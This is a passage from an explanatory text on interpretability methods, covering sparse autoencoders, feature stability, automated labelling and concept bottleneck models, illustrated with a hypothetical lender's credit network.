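The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the m items, with its weight set by λ. The penalty favours descriptions with few active items. Developers usually fix the length of every arrow at 1, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the activities smaller and the arrows longer. In a common variant called TopK, the autoencoder keeps only the k most active items for each case, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

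We can see how this works on the two hidden units that stored three rare facts about an applicant: bankruptcy at (1, 0), a disputed debt at (−0.5, 0.87) and income from abroad at (−0.5, −0.87). Compare two dictionaries that can both rebuild each fact without error:

- One has an item for each fact. An applicant with a single fact activates one item at 1, so the penalty is λ.
- The other has items for the two units themselves, pointing up, down, left and right. A disputed debt activates "left" at 0.5 and "up" at 0.87, so the penalty is 1.37λ.

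Training therefore favours the dictionary that matches the facts, even though nobody supplied the autoencoder with a list of them. This is the method's main attraction, but it depends on the facts being rare, because the comparison holds only for applicants to whom just one fact applies.

The same loss function can also spoil the match between items and facts. For an applicant with both a bankruptcy and a disputed debt, the units hold (0.5, 0.87). In the one-item-per-fact dictionary, each of the two items gets an activity of 0.5, so the rebuilt list is half as large as it should be. If the dictionary has room for a fourth item with the arrow (0.5, 0.87), the autoencoder can rebuild the list exactly with that item alone, at a penalty of λ, but the "bankruptcy" item then stays inactive even though the applicant went bankrupt.

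An item in a learned dictionary can stay inactive on an input it should cover because a more specific item is active instead, which researchers call absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of an item for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own item. Someone who reads "bankruptcy: 0" in the lender's dictionary therefore can't conclude that the applicant has no bankruptcy, because a more specific item may have recorded it.

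Mueller and colleagues tested several kinds of sparse autoencoder on their labelled sentences. Most items responded to only one of the known concepts, which is what the method is meant to achieve. But each concept was usually spread over about ten items, and the best single item matched a concept much less closely than a probe did. The researchers recommend probes to anyone who already knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder is more useful for finding concepts nobody has thought of.

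### Do the same items come back?

If the items were the network's own concepts, we would expect two autoencoders trained on the same activity to find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two autoencoders, each with 32,768 items, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained both on the same eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed.

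The items have no fixed order, so the researchers used a computer to find the one-to-one matching that made the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They compared the items twice, once using the weights that detect each item and once using the weights that rebuild the activity. An item counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each comparison. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because random arrows there are almost always nearly perpendicular.

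Only 42% of the dictionary items were shared between runs. Across nine autoencoders, about 35% of the items in each had no match in the other eight. Two runs on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 items, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but not a list of the concepts the network truly uses.

These percentages depend heavily on the design. Overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries and for autoencoders trained with the older activity penalty instead of TopK. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used both smaller dictionaries and the activity penalty found more than 90% of the items in common.

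Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the items that don't reappear in other training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 items, and counted how often each item in one run had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, but few items were near it, because most reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

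The researchers removed four times as many unstable items as stable ones, to compensate for unstable items being active less often. Removing the stable items still did far more damage to the rebuilt activity and to the model's next-word predictions. Labels for unstable items tended to describe spelling and punctuation, while those for stable items more often described phrases and broader meanings.

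The unstable items differed from run to run but lay in much the same region of the space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues think that the autoencoders often find the same region but use different axes to describe it, much as the lender could describe its borrowers equally well by thrift and job security or by two different mixtures of those traits.

How much this matters depends on what the lender wants to do. According to Joshi and colleagues, linear mixtures of the right variables are enough to separate two classes, and steering a model's behaviour may require only the right group of variables, but editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating each variable. A refusal letter that names a single item as the reason also seems to require this, since another training run might have produced a different item.

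The lender could train several autoencoders and keep only the items that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the items from their runs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries from the most stable ones. After brief further training, the new dictionaries reconstructed the activity almost as well as ordinary ones. Keeping only recurring items makes a name depend less on chance but, as with retrained networks, agreement between runs doesn't show that the name is right.

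Good reconstruction does not guarantee that another training run will find the same items. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Those trained on less data preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference. But in one comparison on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the items strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. A lender that checked only the reconstruction could stop training long before its dictionary stabilized.

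### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can read through 131,000 items by hand, so researchers get a language model to name them. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Collect texts in which an item is strongly active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what these texts have in common.
3. Give a language model the description and some new texts, and have it predict in which of them the item is active. The accuracy of its predictions is the label's score.

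For the lender, step 1 would collect applicants instead of texts. The score is a useful measure of how well the label predicts the item's activity, but it provides no evidence that the network uses the item, because step 3 changes nothing inside the network.

Paulo and Belrose scored each label on 100 texts in which the item was active and 100 in which it wasn't. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Guessing would be right about half the time on such a test, so many labels were only moderately informative. Items found in more runs had better labels on average, but some items found in only one run also had very good labels, so a good label doesn't show that another run would find the same item. One of these single-run items responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865.

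A test with equal numbers of active and inactive cases can also make a label look better than it is. Suppose an item is active for 100 of the lender's 10,000 applicants. Its label, "recent bankruptcy", fits 90 of those 100, but also 5% of the other 9,900.

- On a test with 100 applicants of each kind, the label gives the right answer for 90 + 95 = 185 of 200, or 92.5%.
- Among all 10,000 applicants, it fits 90 active cases and 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 90 of these 585 people, about 15%, activate the item.

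Anyone who took the item to mean "recent bankruptcy" would be wrong about most bankrupt applicants. To check whether a name covers all the cases, we have to test it on cases in their natural proportions and look separately for cases where it is most likely to fail.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make this comparison precise by treating both a concept and an item as sets of cases. A name is exact if the two sets are the same. Otherwise there are missed cases, which belong to the concept but don't activate the item, and extra cases, which activate the item but don't belong. A common measure of the match is

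F1 = 2 × shared / (2 × shared + missed + extra)

Intersection over union is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The "bankruptcy" label scores 180 / (180 + 10 + 495), or about 0.26, although it was right 92.5% of the time on the balanced test.

Zhang and colleagues studied 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B using an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they found the most selective variable among those active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these variables came close to matching their letter. The variable for b was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to respond to a b near the start of a token rather than at the start. A rule describing this variable scored 0.93 on tokens held back for testing but only 0.55 across the whole vocabulary.

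In one autoencoder, the variable for the letter s failed to respond to 682 tokens that start with s. Another variable responded to 306 of those tokens. It roughly stood for the fragment "st" but was also active on "estanding". Neither variable matches anything we would normally count as a concept.

Sometimes a name fits a combination of items better than any single item, and a search for one name per item would miss it. Under the lender's first curved rule, an applicant who earns 30,000 gets the loan with two, three or four accounts. An item that switches on at one threshold can pick out people with more than one account or people with fewer than five, but it can't pick out only the people in between. Two such items can do so together if we count only the people who activate both. In an artificial dataset where other groups surrounded a concept on all sides, Zhang and colleagues raised F1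 from 0.405 with one item to 0.887 with seven.

Labels can score well even when the network has learned nothing. Joshi et al. and Gerasimov et al. both cite 2025 work in which automatic labelling produced plausible names for items from untrained networks with random weights. The lender should therefore run the same procedure on an untrained copy of its network. If those labels score just as well, the scores are weak evidence of what the network learned in training.

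Labels can also improve while the dictionary becomes less faithful to the language model. Ghosh and colleagues trained some autoencoders on activity chosen for its variety instead of a random sample. The labels for these autoencoders scored higher in 79% of the comparisons, but the autoencoders generally preserved the language model's predictions less well.

### Changing a named variable

If an item labelled "age" passes the kind of test that Anthropic's researchers ran on the Golden Gate Bridge direction, changing its activity changes the lender's decisions. The regulator still can't be sure that the network takes age into account, because changing the item's activity may also have altered something else.

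Mueller and colleagues tested whether changing a learned variable tied to one concept also affects others. For each known concept, they took the variable that correlated with it best and set its activity to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. The change usually strengthened the intended concept but often affected unrelated ones too.

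The researchers divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on unrelated ones. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the language model, the type of autoencoder and the training data. The unrelated effects were therefore larger in total, though each could still be smaller than the intended one. A few items did much better than average.

This result is surprising because most of the same items had responded to a single concept when the researchers only observed them. Changing two items at once also had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, but items that don't interfere with each other can still each affect several concepts.

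The experiment covers only four concepts in artificial sentences, and raising an activity to five times its normal maximum may produce effects the network would never show on real text. Still, it shows that the regulator should ask the lender to check whether changing the "age" item also changes variables such as income and length of credit history. If it does, the test doesn't show that age itself made the difference.

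One possible remedy for interference between learned variables is to train them to have separate effects. Joshi and colleagues mention work from 2026 in which a penalty that pushed the variables' directions towards right angles reduced this interference. Mueller and colleagues warn that such a penalty may not be enough, because the variables they studied had geometrically separate effects and still changed unrelated concepts.

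### Directions that come with words

For a model that produces language, researchers can start from the words instead. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, assign each word in the vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to say it, now or later. They do this as follows:

1. They calculate how a small change in one layer would alter the values in the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points.
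2. They average these effects over a thousand texts, so that the result reflects the model's general tendencies and not one context. The average is a table of numbers, J.
3. They multiply J by W, the weights that turn the final layer into a score for each word. Each row of WJ is then the direction for one word.

Each direction comes with a name, so there is no separate labelling step. The researchers tested the directions mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was strongly active just before the answer, and when they swapped it for the direction for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

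To find out how much of a concept these word directions capture, the researchers recorded the model's activity when it was asked to talk about various concepts. They split each concept's activity into the part that a combination of 16 word directions could express and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Yet when they replaced it with another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

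The other 93% of what the model represents may include ordinary things with names, such as grammar or position in the text, that these directions weren't built to find. The directions also cover only words that the model treats as a single token, so the method can't directly express "credit history". Still, the experiment shows that the small part expressible in words controls what the model says about a concept.

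A concept can affect the model's output even when the word for it isn't among the strongest words in the model's internal activity. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it only to continue the passage, it produced an adjective, but "adjective" wasn't among the strongest words. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared. The model had followed the grammatical rule both times. An auditor who doesn't find the word "age" therefore can't rule out that the model uses age.

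Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to the difference between a deliberate plan, which people can describe, and the brain's unnoticed control of posture. The method can't help with the lender's network, because that network outputs only a credit score. It would apply if the lender used a language model to assess applications.

### When there is no word

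All these methods assume that people already have a suitable word or description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people often lack one, because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They propose coining new words, both for human concepts that we want machines to learn and for machine concepts that we need to learn. A good new word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something precise.

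In one demonstration, researchers taught language models one new word for controlling the length of an answer and another for getting more varied answers. This shows that a new word can work as a control. But both words concern qualities that people already understand, so the demonstration doesn't show how well people could learn a concept that began in the machine.

The lender could try the proposal on b, income in tens of thousands minus the number of open accounts, by calling it "brell". Unlike "financial resilience", this word has no misleading associations. The lender could then write to Ben that his brell is −2 and that he needs at least 1. If the letter included the definition, Ben could check the figure against his records and see that closing three accounts would be enough.

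Ben can understand the variable mainly because it has a definition. The word only saves him and the lender from repeating that definition. People could also invent a word for a hidden unit that combines 23 variables, but Ben would have no practical way to calculate his value or understand why it was low. People would have to learn such a word from examples, as children learn "dog".

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. They searched its network for directions linked to its choice of plans. They kept the directions that another network could learn from example positions and that seemed unfamiliar from human games, then tested whether chess experts could learn them too.

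Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions to such positions, and then tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions. None needed a word for the concept, so people can apparently learn at least some machine concepts directly from examples.

Joshi and colleagues call this evidence remarkable, but they warn that success in practice may not carry over to new conditions. With only four people, we also can't estimate how often such teaching would work. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with puzzles, or from a better idea of the sort of move AlphaZero prefers, rather than from learning the intended concept.

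Lending would be a harder test than chess, because grandmasters have spent decades learning to see patterns on a board and can play out a position to find out why a move works. A loan officer who studied enough examples might learn to predict which applicants had a high value on an unnamed variable. This would help the officer predict decisions, but the officer still couldn't state the reason in a letter to Ben.

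### Building the names in

Developers can require a network to compute named concepts first, instead of looking for names afterwards. Koh and colleagues proposed this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the model predicts a set of concepts from the inputs, and another part computes the output from those concepts alone, which makes them a bottleneck.

Suppose the lender replaces its two columns with a year of each applicant's bank transactions. Loan officers mark in the old files whether each borrower had a stable income and whether repayments took up too much of it. The network turns the transactions into two numbers between 0 and 1, c1 for "stable income" and c2 for "heavy repayments", and the score is s = c1 − c2.

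| Applicant | Stable income, c1 | Heavy repayments, c2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Approve |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | Refuse |
| Ben after a correction | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Approve |

The lender can tell Ben that his repayments are too heavy for his income. If the network had mistaken transfers to his own savings account for repayments, he could point this out, and an officer could correct c2 by hand. The regulator can also see that stable income counts in an applicant's favour and heavy repayments count against them.

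The explanation covers only the second part of the model. Ben knows that he would get the loan if c2 fell to 0.8, but he doesn't know which payments to stop to lower it that far. The network that computes c2 from hundreds of transactions may be as hard to understand as any other.

Koh and colleagues tested their models on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying birds in photographs, using concepts such as wing colour. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and became more accurate when people corrected the models' mistakes about the concepts. These tasks were favourable because doctors and birdwatchers already had lists of relevant concepts. The officers' two concepts probably leave out much of the information in a bank statement that helps predict repayment.

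### When a named variable carries something else

A model can bypass the bottleneck by encoding extra information in the named variables, which researchers call leakage. Suppose homeowners repay more often than tenants with equally stable incomes, and the lender has no concept for home ownership. The network could give homeowners with a stable income a c1 of 0.9 and tenants with the same income stability a c1 of 0.7.

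If the lender counts anything above 0.5 as stable, both values agree with the officers' labels, so "stable income" looks perfectly accurate. But consider a homeowner and a tenant who both have a stable income and a c2 of 0.8:

- The homeowner scores 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and gets the loan.
- The tenant scores 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, and the lender refuses.

The lender would tell the tenant that their income wasn't stable enough for their repayments, even though it is as stable as the homeowner's and the difference comes from renting. The same could happen with age or ethnicity if the transactions reveal them.

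Training can reward this behaviour. When developers train both parts together, they typically minimise

loss on the outcomes + μ × loss on the concepts

where μ sets how much the concepts count. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, −ln c1 for a borrower with a stable income, the concept loss is 0.11 when c1 is 0.9 and 0.36 when it is 0.7. Lowering c1 for tenants therefore costs 0.25μ per tenant. If it improves the predictions of repayment by more than that, training will favour it.

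c1 passes two of the three tests from the beginning of the section, since people can decode "stable income" from it and the network uses it. It fails the other because the name doesn't cover everything that c1 contains. To detect the leak, the lender could try to predict home ownership from c1 among only the borrowers whom the officers marked as having a stable income. If that works, c1 also carries information about home ownership. The lender could then replace c1 with the officers' own label and see which decisions change.

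There are several ways to reduce leakage, and each has a cost:

- **Train in stages.** The lender can train the concept part on the officers' labels alone, before it uses any records of repayment. The network then has no incentive to hide home ownership in c1. It may still give homeowners higher values by accident, for instance because regular mortgage payments make it more confident that their income is stable, and the scoring part can exploit the difference.
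- **Round the concepts.** If the model turns c1 and c2 into 0 or 1 before computing the score, the homeowner and the tenant both score 1 − 1 = 0 and get the loan. But rounding also erases the difference between slightly heavy and crushing repayments. With many concepts, mistakes in the yes-or-no values can still form a pattern that carries other information.
- **Add the missing concept.** The lender can make "owns a home" a named variable. The explanation becomes honest, and the regulator can decide whether the lender may use it. This requires someone to discover what was missing and label it in the old files.
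- **Add an unnamed variable.** The model can have a separate variable, r, for whatever helps to predict repayment and isn't in the named concepts. This takes away much of the incentive to leak and can restore accuracy.

With the last option, the score might be s = c1 − c2 + r. The lender could measure how often r decides the outcome by setting it to 0 and counting the decisions that change. If that happened for 3% of applicants, the other 97% would get the same decision from the two named concepts alone. For the 3%, r would change the decision, and the lender would still have no word for it to put in the letter.
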